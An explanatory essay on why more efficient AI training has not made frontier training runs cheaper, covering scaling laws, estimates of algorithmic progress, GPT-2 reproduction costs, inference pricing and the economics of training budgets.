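# Why more efficient AI training has not made the largest training runs cheap

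## What does it mean to say that training an AI model gets cheaper?

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. The training program feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next batch. The machines that do this arithmetic account for much of what a developer pays.

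Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. "Compute" can also mean the chips that do the arithmetic, as when a company says it is short of compute.

Training has two stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model works through a very large amount of data; a language model mostly learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text. Post-training is any training after that. It may be fine-tuning on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, or reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. The final training run takes a model through both stages and produces the version a developer releases. *Final training runs account for a minority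 of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses this definition, and where a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, counts the base model's compute only once.

What a developer gets for more compute is fairly predictable, because of scaling laws: fitted curves that relate a model's error to the compute, data and parameters that went into training it. The error is usually the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) was an early systematic study of such curves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep-learning theory, describes the simplest kind, a power law, which one can write as

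L = L∞ + k / C^α

L is the loss, C the compute, k a constant, and L∞ a floor that no amount of compute gets below. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls towards the floor, and in language models it tends to be small. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times the compute would still leave 79% of the gap between the loss and the floor, and halving the gap would take about 1,000 times the compute. This is why people in the field talk about compute in multiples, and why a 10% saving attracts little interest. The curve is only a fit to past runs, and its slope can differ from one regime to another, so a developer who extends it to a much bigger run can't be sure it will hold.

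Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a fuller version that separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of tokens of training data, D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is again the floor. The middle term is the error from having too small a model, and the last term is the error from having too little data. Training compute in FLOP is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. For any amount of compute, some split between parameters and data gives the lowest error, and a developer who gets the split wrong wastes compute.

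### A curve that shifts to the left

A graph can show compute along the bottom, on a scale where each step multiplies it by ten, and a model's ability up the side. Ability here means something a researcher can measure, such as the loss or a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. With a given training method, the curve rises from left to right. A better method moves the whole curve to the left.

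When training becomes more efficient, a given level of ability takes less compute to reach, and a given amount of compute produces a more capable model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect means that more developers can afford the old level of ability, and the performance effect means that every developer, including the one with the most money, can afford a higher level than before. Much of the confusion over "cheaper" training comes from noticing only the access effect.

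A better training method can be simple. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Ho and colleagues calculate that this change cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the leading models of the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, treats filtered or better-chosen training data as the same kind of improvement as a new algorithm, since both lower the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

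The size of the shift has a name, the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define step by step:

1. Train a model as well as possible with the old method and an amount of compute C, and record its score.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the new method, and record the new, higher score.
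3. Work out how much compute, C′, the old method would have needed to reach that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would have needed five times the compute to perform as well, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues apply this measure to Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. Toolformer beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests is above 20. On question-answering tests, the bigger model that Toolformer beat had used about 7 times its compute, so we can conclude only that the gain there is at least 7.

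So a gain is always measured on a particular test. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to improve performance generally, while giving a model a calculator mostly helps with arithmetic. They took their scores from other people's papers rather than running experiments, and they have little confidence in any single estimate.

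Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In an early measurement from image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute seven years later. Even in this simple case, the gain depends on the baseline. AlexNet reached almost all of its final accuracy about two-thirds of the way through training, and counting only the compute used up to that point lowers the gain from 44 times to 30.

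Effective compute combines the two sources of improvement in one number by multiplying the compute a developer uses by the compute-equivalent gain over an older method. A run of 10^25 FLOP using methods with a gain of 5 over those of 2023 has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, meaning a developer using 2023 methods would have needed that much compute to match it. The number depends on which older method is used for comparison, so that method has to be stated.

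Epoch AI points out that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has an access effect without a performance effect. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability. But if the best model in the world took 10^25 FLOP to train, distilling from it does not let anyone reach a higher level with another 10^25 FLOP.

### Three costs under one name

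The phrase "the cost of training" can refer to three quite different amounts of money.

The cost that falls is the cost of training a model to a level of ability that an earlier model already reached. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also put the cloud bill for training GPT-3 in 2020 at $4.6 million or more, and note that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

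The cost of training can also refer to the cost of the largest training run of the day. The level of ability this buys changes every year, because developers keep aiming higher. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the cost of training frontier models, the most capable at a given date, has been rising by a factor of 3.5 a year.

The cost of a model can also include all the research compute behind it. Before the final run, a developer pays for experiments at various sizes, for synthetic data (training examples that other models generate) and for models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models.

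A headline figure can be any of these, and it often takes some research to find out which. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was reported to have cost $4.6 million to train. *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) quotes the chief executive, Yang Zhilin, as replying that this "is not an official number" and that the cost is hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments". So even an accurate price for the final run would leave out much of what Moonshot spent to learn how to do it.

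It is also a mistake to judge a company's efficiency by comparing its overall spending on AI development with the price of one model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and its own internal use of Claude in the first half of 2026. That is over 1,000 times the unconfirmed $4.6 million price for one Moonshot model, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is more wasteful. The Anthropic estimate covers six months of everything the company did with its chips apart from serving users, including internal use that may have had nothing to do with research.

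### From operations to dollars

Algorithmic progress lowers the number of operations, and a budget is in dollars. The two do not move in step: as OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* notes, a training bill in dollars also depends on the hardware, on how well the developer uses it, and on the cloud infrastructure around it. Denain and Wu convert one into the other with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

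Peak FLOP per second is a chip's theoretical maximum speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real training run achieves, which is below 1 because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Everything before the last multiplication gives the number of chip-hours, and the price per chip-hour is the cost of renting one chip for one hour.

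A training run of 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips would cost about $19 million at $2 per chip-hour. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 30% utilisation it performs about 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The run therefore needs about 9.4 million chip-hours, or about 4,300 chips running continuously for 90 days.

The estimated cost of a run is uncertain. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation between 15% and 35% for pre-training and a price between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour. The same run costs $12 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $56 million at the lowest utilisation and highest price. Market prices also vary with how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the H100, which has the same peak speed as the H800, rented for $2.74, while the median advertised price was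 $3.53. Those prices would put the run at $26 million and $33 million. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation than pre-training because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which keeps chips further below their peak speed. Two runs with identical FLOP counts can therefore cost rather different amounts.

### Three years of falling and rising costs

The cost of a fixed ability can fall while the cost of the largest run rises, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 a year, close to what Ho and colleagues found for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Suppose also that the compute used in the largest run grows by a factor of 5 a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020. Both rates are uncertain, and they serve here only as round numbers for the calculation. Everything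 starts at 1.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for the starting ability | 1 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/27 |
| Compute used in the largest run | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Effective compute of the largest run | 1 | 15 | 225 | 3,375 |

After three years, matching the original level of ability takes 1/27 of the compute it did at the start. The largest run uses 125 times as much compute as before, and each operation achieves as much as 27 did at the start, so the run's effective compute is about 3,400 times the starting value. If the scaling law has the exponent of 0.1 used earlier, this increase reduces the loss above the floor to 44% of its starting value.

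If the starting run is the $19 million one, and chip prices and utilisation stay the same, reaching the old ability then costs about $0.7 million and the new largest run costs about $2.3 billion. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, or about 3.3 times over three years. If rental prices passed on all of that gain, reaching the old ability would cost about $210,000 and the largest run about $710 million. Better chips and better methods both lower the cost of reaching the same ability, but a developer whose runs grow by a factor of 5 a year still spends more each year. The calculation leaves out research compute, and neither growth rate determines how fast spending on it rises.

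The figure of 3,400 also depends on the assumption that a method which saves a factor of 27 on a run of the original size saves the same factor on a run 125 times larger. On the graph, this means that the curve moves left without changing its slope. Epoch AI calls this picture oversimplified. The gain on the largest run is more than a factor of 27 if the new methods make the curve steeper, and less if they make it flatter.

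## How fast is the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falling?

Published estimates of how much the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls each year range from a factor of about 1.6 to a factor of about 60. Because the rate compounds, over five years a rate of 1.6 cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 10, a rate of 3 by about 240, and a rate of 10 by 100,000.

Researchers can't look the rate up, so they mostly infer it from existing models and rough estimates of their training compute. Developers often keep the training compute of their best models secret, and benchmarks stop being useful once the best models get nearly every question right. It would also help to train a model with 2020 methods and 2026 levels of compute, but hardly anyone pays for such a run. There are two main ways to infer the rate.

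### A line through the cheapest models

The simpler method estimates the trend separately for each level of ability. A researcher picks a score and lists the models that reach it, with their release dates and training compute. She keeps the earliest model and each later one that used less compute than all the models before it. She then plots compute against release date, with compute on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, and fits a straight line. If the line drops one step a year, the compute needed is falling tenfold a year. She repeats this for many scores and takes the median or average slope as the estimate.

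This method needs no theory of how ability depends on compute, but it assumes that record-setting models were trained about as efficiently as the best practice of their day allowed. If the first developer to reach a score used wasteful methods and a huge budget, the line starts too high and exaggerates how fast the compute needed is falling. Anson Ho gives an extreme case in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models falls by a factor of 5 a month, or 5^12 (about 240 million) a year. At another level of ability, the line fell by a factor of 30,000 a year. Ho treats such numbers as outliers and pays more attention to the median, though he says they undermine his trust in the approach.

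### An equation for ability, compute and date

The other way is to write down an equation for how ability depends on compute and date, and fit it to all the models at once. A simple version is

S = a + k × log10(C) + g × t

A model's score can be modelled as S = a + k log₁₀(C) + gt, where C is its training compute, t is its release date in years, and a is a constant. Ten times the compute adds k points with the same methods, and a year of better methods adds g points with the same compute. Gaining those g points from compute alone would take 10^(g/k) times as much compute, so the compute needed for a fixed score falls by that factor each year. If ten times the compute adds 10 points and a year of better methods adds 5, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, each year.

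The result depends heavily on k. If ten times the compute adds only 5 points, the same g gives a rate of 10 a year. k is hard to estimate because later models have usually had both more compute and better methods, so their effects are hard to separate cleanly in the data.

The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill raised this objection to one of Anson Ho's own papers. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit counts both effects as the effect of compute, so k comes out too large and progress looks too slow. If some developers instead use enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor methods, compute looks less useful than it is, so k comes out too small and progress looks too fast. Ho accepts that the bias could go either way. He calls the objection potentially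 devastating and says that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated.

### The estimates

The most cited estimate, from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper, is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year. It is best treated as historical because it covers only pre-training and its data end in 2023, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Those models are trained with heavy reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. With updated data, the 95% interval for the yearly factor runs from 1.5 to 64.

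A longer or more recent comparison needs a measure of ability that stays useful as models improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the abilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks on one scale, so they could compare models that never took the same test. Their main estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 6 a year, with intervals that reach from 2 to 50 depending on the family of models. They got a factor of 20 when they fitted the relationship by ordinary least squares, the textbook method, and about 10 when they drew lines through the models that used the least compute, with individual lines giving anywhere from 2 to 400. The choice of method can therefore change the central estimate by more than a factor of 3.

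Aaron Scher got the highest numbers with the line method, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index of benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute a year. When he weights the ability levels by how much he trusts each, the average is about 60-fold, which means the compute needed halves about every two months. He expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Scher notes that these figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a level falls after somebody has reached it, and that the methods behind the most capable models may improve at a different rate.

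Scher's work and the *Rosetta Stone* paper are less independent than they look, since both depend on outside guesses about how much compute secretive companies used. Anson Ho points to a single comparison that gives a lower figure. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Judging by how MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's older models, the improvement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2 to 5 each year.

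His overall guess, including post-training, is that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. He admits that his guess might change from one day to the next. His evidence seems to me strong enough to support a severalfold fall each year for ability measured by benchmarks, but too weak to distinguish a factor of 4 from a factor of 15.

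Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, estimates the rate from the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition that began in 2024. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The data are fixed, and the main track limits the model to about 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Every record comes with its code and training curves. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) finds a total gain of roughly 30 times, which is a factor of about 1.6 a year over the seven years since GPT-2.

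The rate of 1.6 depends on spreading the 30-fold gain over seven years. Contestants made that gain in about two years, which would give a rate of more than 5 times a year. Gundlach uses the longer period because the contest starts from a GPT-2-style model, so its records roughly retrace what the field learned after 2019. Some of the tricks also work only at this size or on this target, as the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said of a few of them. But 1.6 is close to the rate of 1.58 that Gundlach's group found by running experiments at a similar scale on methods from 2012 to 2023.

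| Estimate | How they got it | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Equation and lines | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mainly an equation | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 2–50 (95%, across model families) |
| MIRI | Lines | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times | 2–200 (80%, around a guess of 20) |
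| Anson Ho | Judgement | All training | 10 times | 2–50 (80%) |
| Gundlach | Contest records | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | Not given |

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The gap between 1.6 and 10 is partly due to what each number covers. Gundlach's contestants can't improve the data or use a bigger model, and they do no post-training. They also work at one small scale, so the contest would miss any method whose gain grows with the size of the run.

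Post-training is a problem for all the other estimates. The 2024 paper leaves it out. Later work uses the scores of finished models, which include any gains from post-training, but mostly compares them with pre-training compute alone, because there is little public information about the rest. This understates how much compute recent models used. If a new model used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, and an old one used almost none, the new model's true total is twice the recorded figure. Over a two-year comparison, this would reduce a measured rate of 10 times per year to about 7, still well above 3.

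Much of the recent improvement also came from post-training. Anson Ho cites an estimate he co-wrote that the first reasoning models improved results on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and on a set of competition mathematics problems by as much as roughly ten times the compute would have. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training progress at threefold a year, without giving its reasoning.

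Developers also train their models with the well-known tests in mind. If this raises a model's score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure, the compute needed for a given score falls faster than the compute needed for a given level of ability. Anson Ho thinks this should make us only slightly more sceptical, since models apply some of what they learn to other tasks, though he can't say how much.

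#### Better data or better algorithms?

If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell by a factor of 10 each year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, should have needed about a million times less compute than GPT-2's methods would have required to reach the same ability. But both models are Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and DeepSeek's changes to that design don't seem large enough to account for a factor of a million.

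In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes estimated the total gain from improvements to the learning algorithm itself. He excludes the Transformer and the 2022 correction to how developers split compute between parameters and data. He credits a factor of 2 or 3 to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, less than 1.5 to five smaller changes combined, and perhaps 2 to anything he may have missed. Together, these multiply to less than 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and much of his tally comes from Gundlach's earlier experiments, so his estimate is not independent of Gundlach's.

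If algorithms account for so little of the fall, the obvious candidate for the rest is better data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues for this explanation, and Anson Ho sees a lot of merit in it. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web text. Now they filter it heavily, choose the mixture carefully, pay experts to write examples, and generate synthetic data for the tasks they care about. Surge AI, which sells training data, had reached over $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Models have also kept improving while training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by methods that help only in larger runs.

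Gundlach is less convinced, because much of what looks like better data might be better use of data. GPT-2's developers passed over the same text many times, perhaps ten or twenty, and probably chose a poor balance between model size and amount of data. He suspects that better quality alone, with the amount of data fixed, gave a gain of 2 to 4 times over the period. Counting everything to do with data and its use raises the speedrun's gain from 30 times to about 300, and the yearly rate from 1.6 to about 2.2. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the right examples may matter far more than they do for predicting ordinary text.

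A better optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters, is free to use once someone has published it, but a set of problems written by mathematicians costs money to make, and its owner can keep it private. The problem set reduces the compute needed for the final training run but adds to the research bill behind the model, so when compute falls, some of the spending may only have moved from the training run to research.

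#### The compute of the teacher

Distillation similarly shifts compute to the training of another model. Anson Ho uses the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute. This is usually counted as a gain of more than 30 times, but that leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Teacher and student together took 103% of BERT's compute. Training on synthetic data from a larger model affects the measured gain in the same way.

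Counting only the student model's compute is fair for a company that wants an ability existing models already have and can use someone else's model as a teacher, since it pays little or nothing for the teacher's compute. The count is misleading only about the frontier, which distillation doesn't advance. Distillation also doesn't explain everything, since several studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. Anson Ho thinks that data matters, and so do methods that favour large runs, but he isn't sure that either fully accounts for the numbers.

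#### Counting the same gain twice

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave an estimate, guessing that the compute needed was falling by a factor of about 4 a year, up from the 1.68 that his team had published in 2020. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. For example, a company's chips might run at 60% of their peak speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. They have made the system 1.5 times faster and might well count that as progress, but an outsider who compares the two years sees only more chips running at the same 60%. Multiplying the company's growth in compute by the engineers' 1.5 would count the same gain twice.

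Byrnes only suspects this, and he says he feels odd lecturing Amodei about how to train language models. But it explains why an insider, who sees every fix, may honestly report a higher rate than an outsider would measure.

### A worked case: GPT-2 for $73

GPT-2 is a good test case because its cost is known fairly well and people keep reproducing it. OpenAI trained it in early 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, the run cost about $43,000. Seven years later, nanochat, a small open training program by Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2 on CORE, a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests. The run took three hours on eight H100s and cost $73, about 600 times less. Both prices cover a single run and exclude earlier experiments.

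Byrnes offers a rough split of the 600. The yearly rates in the last column follow from spreading each factor over seven years.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 times | 1.29 |
| Better learning methods | 5 times | 1.26 |
| Faster software on the same chips | 2.5 times | 1.14 |
| Better data | 8 times | 1.35 |
| All together | 600 times | 2.49 |

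Only two of these lines, learning methods and data, reduce the number of operations. Together they cut it by a factor of 40, or about 1.7 times a year. So even if the price of matching GPT-2 fell by 2.5 times a year, the compute needed may have fallen more slowly than the usual estimate of 3 times a year.

Byrnes calls his split a quick plausibility check, and he chose the factors partly so that they would multiply to the right total. The hardware factor is the easiest to check. A TPU v3 had a peak speed of about 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so a dollar bought up to 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP. Nanochat's H100s cost about $3.04 an hour each and have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so a dollar bought up to 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. That is 6.2 times as much, which agrees with Byrnes's guess. But Nvidia quotes more than one peak speed for the H100, depending on the kind of arithmetic. Gundlach uses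 one that is twice as high, which would make the hardware factor about 12 and leave a factor of only about 50 for all improvements in software and data. Depending on which peak speed is used, everything except hardware improved by a factor of between 1.7 and 1.9 a year.

The data line looks too high. Karpathy had already reproduced GPT-2 in 2024 for $672, and Gundlach has estimated why this was cheaper than OpenAI's original run. He attributes a factor of about 10 to hardware. Karpathy also needed about a third as many operations, because he trained on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages, and went through it only once. That leaves a factor of a bit more than 2 for faster software. Gundlach warns that his figures for prices and for the number of passes OpenAI made over its data could each be off by a factor of four. He assumed ten passes, partly because assuming twenty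 would put the software factor below 1, which would mean that training software had become slower.

Nanochat also trains on FineWeb-Edu, so the $672 price probably already included most of the benefit of better text. But the price fell by another factor of 9 in about two years, on chips that cost nearly the same. Most of that drop must have come from methods and software, perhaps including better ways of using the same text. If so, Byrnes's factor of 8 for data should be closer to Gundlach's 3 or 4, and learning methods should get more of the credit. The comparison is loose, though, because Karpathy's earlier reproduction matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, not on CORE.

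Measuring from GPT-2 overstates the progress since. Part of the 600-fold saving comes from no longer going over the same text ten or more times, a mistake that developers could fix only once. Nanochat's saving was also on a $73 run, so it gives little reason to expect that anyone could reproduce a $100 million model for a 600th of its cost seven years later.

### The price of using a model

Most headlines about AI getting cheaper are about inference, or running a trained model. The price of an answer is the number of tokens the model reads and writes multiplied by the price per token.

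In a September 2026 report for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the price of reaching a given test score had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. They used the line method with dollars in place of compute, finding the cheapest model that reached each score at each date. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the report, lists five tests of mathematics, science and game skill. On GPQA, OpenAI's o3 reached a given score in early 2025 at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at $0.0004 a question, which is 725 times lower when calculated from the unrounded prices.

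*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running benchmarks fell more slowly, by 5 to 10 times a year. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level of ability. It used the price per token, so it did not account for the much longer answers that reasoning models write. Emberson and Roodman also count the tokens used.

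None of these figures measures how fast training is getting cheaper, partly because a price includes the seller's profit. According to Pplware, Emberson and Roodman find that the price of a new level of ability falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it (about 75 times a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (about 5 times a year). One possible explanation, which they suggest but don't test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until its competitors arrive. If so, competition would lower the price somewhat even if nobody found a better method. Cheaper chips account for another part of the fall, though the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar is uncertain, with a 90% interval from Epoch AI of 36% to 66%.

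Training is also a fixed cost, which developers can spread over any number of answers. A developer that spends $100 million training a model needs to earn a tenth of a cent per answer to recover that cost over 100 billion answers, or a hundredth of a cent over a trillion. The price per answer could therefore fall even if the training run cost the same.

A developer can also spend more on training to make answers cheaper. It might train a very large model, use it to teach a small one, and sell access to the small one. Answers then cost less because the small model takes less arithmetic to run, but the developer has to pay for training both models. Byrnes thinks this practice is the main reason inference has become more efficient.

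Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic needed to run a model at a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 3 a year. To get this figure, they look only at open models, where competition leaves less room to charge a premium, and divide out the effect of cheaper hardware. Ho and colleagues found the same rate in 2024 for the arithmetic needed in pre-training. The match does not confirm either estimate, because a company can make models more efficient to run without making them more efficient to train, and vice versa.

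## Why do the largest training runs keep growing when training gets more efficient?

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that better methods usually lead companies to spend more on training. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls severalfold every year, a developer content with its model could instead cut its training budget every year. Investors seem to have expected such cuts in early 2025, when Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, built on one with a stated training cost of about $6 million. Amodei called the fall baffling.

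Amodei illustrates the argument with a hypothetical example. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, a developer can reach 60% for $50 million. But a developer that had already budgeted $100 million can spend it all and reach about 66%. Amodei thinks companies nearly always do this, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. Epoch AI made a similar case in a 2025 essay, which also describes a substitution effect. As AI gets cheaper and better, businesses buy it in place of other things, above all human labour, so total spending on AI can rise even though each task costs less.

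Amodei writes in one part of his essay that companies "spend more, not less". In another he makes the weaker claim that they put the savings into smarter models "for the same huge cost we were originally planning to spend". If the weaker claim is right, better methods don't change budgets, and something else is making them grow.

### What a saving does to the best budget

A simple model of one developer's choice shows when each claim holds. The developer chooses how much compute, C, to use for a run, and each unit costs p. Its training method has efficiency A, measured against some older method, so the run's effective compute is AC. V(AC) is the money the developer expects to earn from a model trained with that much effective compute. The developer wants to make this as large as possible:

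profit = V(AC) − pC

It should keep adding compute until the next unit would earn only what it costs. If V′ is the extra value of one more unit of effective compute, that point is where

A × V′(AC) = p

A better method raises A, so each unit of compute buys more effective compute. It also moves the developer further along the curve V, where one more unit of effective compute is usually worth less. Multiplying both sides by C shows which influence wins:

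pC = AC × V′(AC)

The best budget for a training run is roughly 100 times the money that 1% more effective compute would bring in. A better training method therefore raises the best budget only if an extra 1% is worth more dollars on a large run than on a small one.

Suppose V = k(AC)^b, where A is training efficiency, C is the training budget, k is a constant, and b is between 0 and 1. A 1% increase in AC is then worth more on larger runs, and the best budget grows as A^(b/(1−b)). With b = 0.5, tripling efficiency triples the best budget. If V = k ln(AC), a 1% increase is worth the same at any size, and the best budget stays at k however efficient training becomes. If the model's value approaches a ceiling, as with V = −k(AC)^(−g), where g is positive and V is the model's value minus the ceiling, the best budget shrinks as A^(−g/(1+g)).

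The table applies these formulas to three years in which efficiency triples each year, for a total gain of 27 times, and the price of compute stays the same. All amounts start at 1.

| Value of the model | Best budget after three years | Effective compute of the run |
|---|---|---|
| k(AC)^0.5 | 27 | 729 |
| k(AC)^0.25 | 3 | 81 |
| k ln(AC) | 1 | 27 |
| −k(AC)^(−1), which has a ceiling | 0.19 | 5.2 |

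The run's effective compute grows in every row, so the developer gets a better model even where it cuts its budget by four fifths. Cheaper chips have the same effect, since halving p changes the best budget by the same amount as doubling A.

In Amodei's coding example, every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. If each point is worth the same amount of money, V is logarithmic and the best budget stays flat as efficiency improves. The budget rises only if later points are worth more than earlier ones. Amodei believes they are, and suggests that another factor of ten in training might be the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's. If each tenfold increase in effective compute doubles what the model earns, b is 0.30, and a method that doubles efficiency raises the best budget by 35%. If each tenfold increase triples earnings, the same method raises the budget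 by 88%.

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, work out a fuller version, in which a company chooses the size of its model, the amount of training data and the number of tokens to sell. Each customer buys only if the model is good enough for their purposes, and a parameter γ describes how widely those requirements are spread. At γ = −1, the price customers will pay rises in proportion to the model's quality. At 0 it rises with the logarithm of quality, and above 0 it levels off towards a ceiling. If a better method improves the use of parameters and data in the same proportion, their bound on training spending rises with efficiency when γ is below 0 and falls when γ is above 0, the same dividing line as in the simpler model.

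Hao and Merrill treat γ = 0 as a weak starting assumption, and under it companies currently spend more on training than would be most profitable. For the current trend to be the most profitable, γ has to be about −0.77, meaning that customers' willingness to pay barely flattens as models improve. Because their formulas give upper bounds on growth, this result suggests that today's spending could make sense, but it is rather weak evidence that it does.

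They also describe a case where efficiency cuts spending no matter how much customers want better models. A developer that has used up all the suitable data gains little from training a larger model. The number of operations in its best run is then fixed, so cheaper operations reduce its bill.

#### Rivals and budget limits

Hao and Merrill assume a monopoly, so they leave out competition, one of the main reasons developers give for spending so much. Open models that run on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year, and Epoch AI concludes that a company would find it hard to keep a market advantage if its models stopped improving.

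Competition can keep budgets high even in a market that has stopped growing. Suppose two developers split a market worth R in proportion to the effective compute of their models. If both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, the split stays the same, and neither can spend less without losing share. Each developer's best budget stays at R/4 however efficient training becomes, so in this case spending rises only if the market grows.

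In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why his company didn't buy far more compute, given what he expects of AI. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more than $300 billion would. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei agreed there would be some gain but said that a company that buys compute a year before the demand arrives can go bankrupt.

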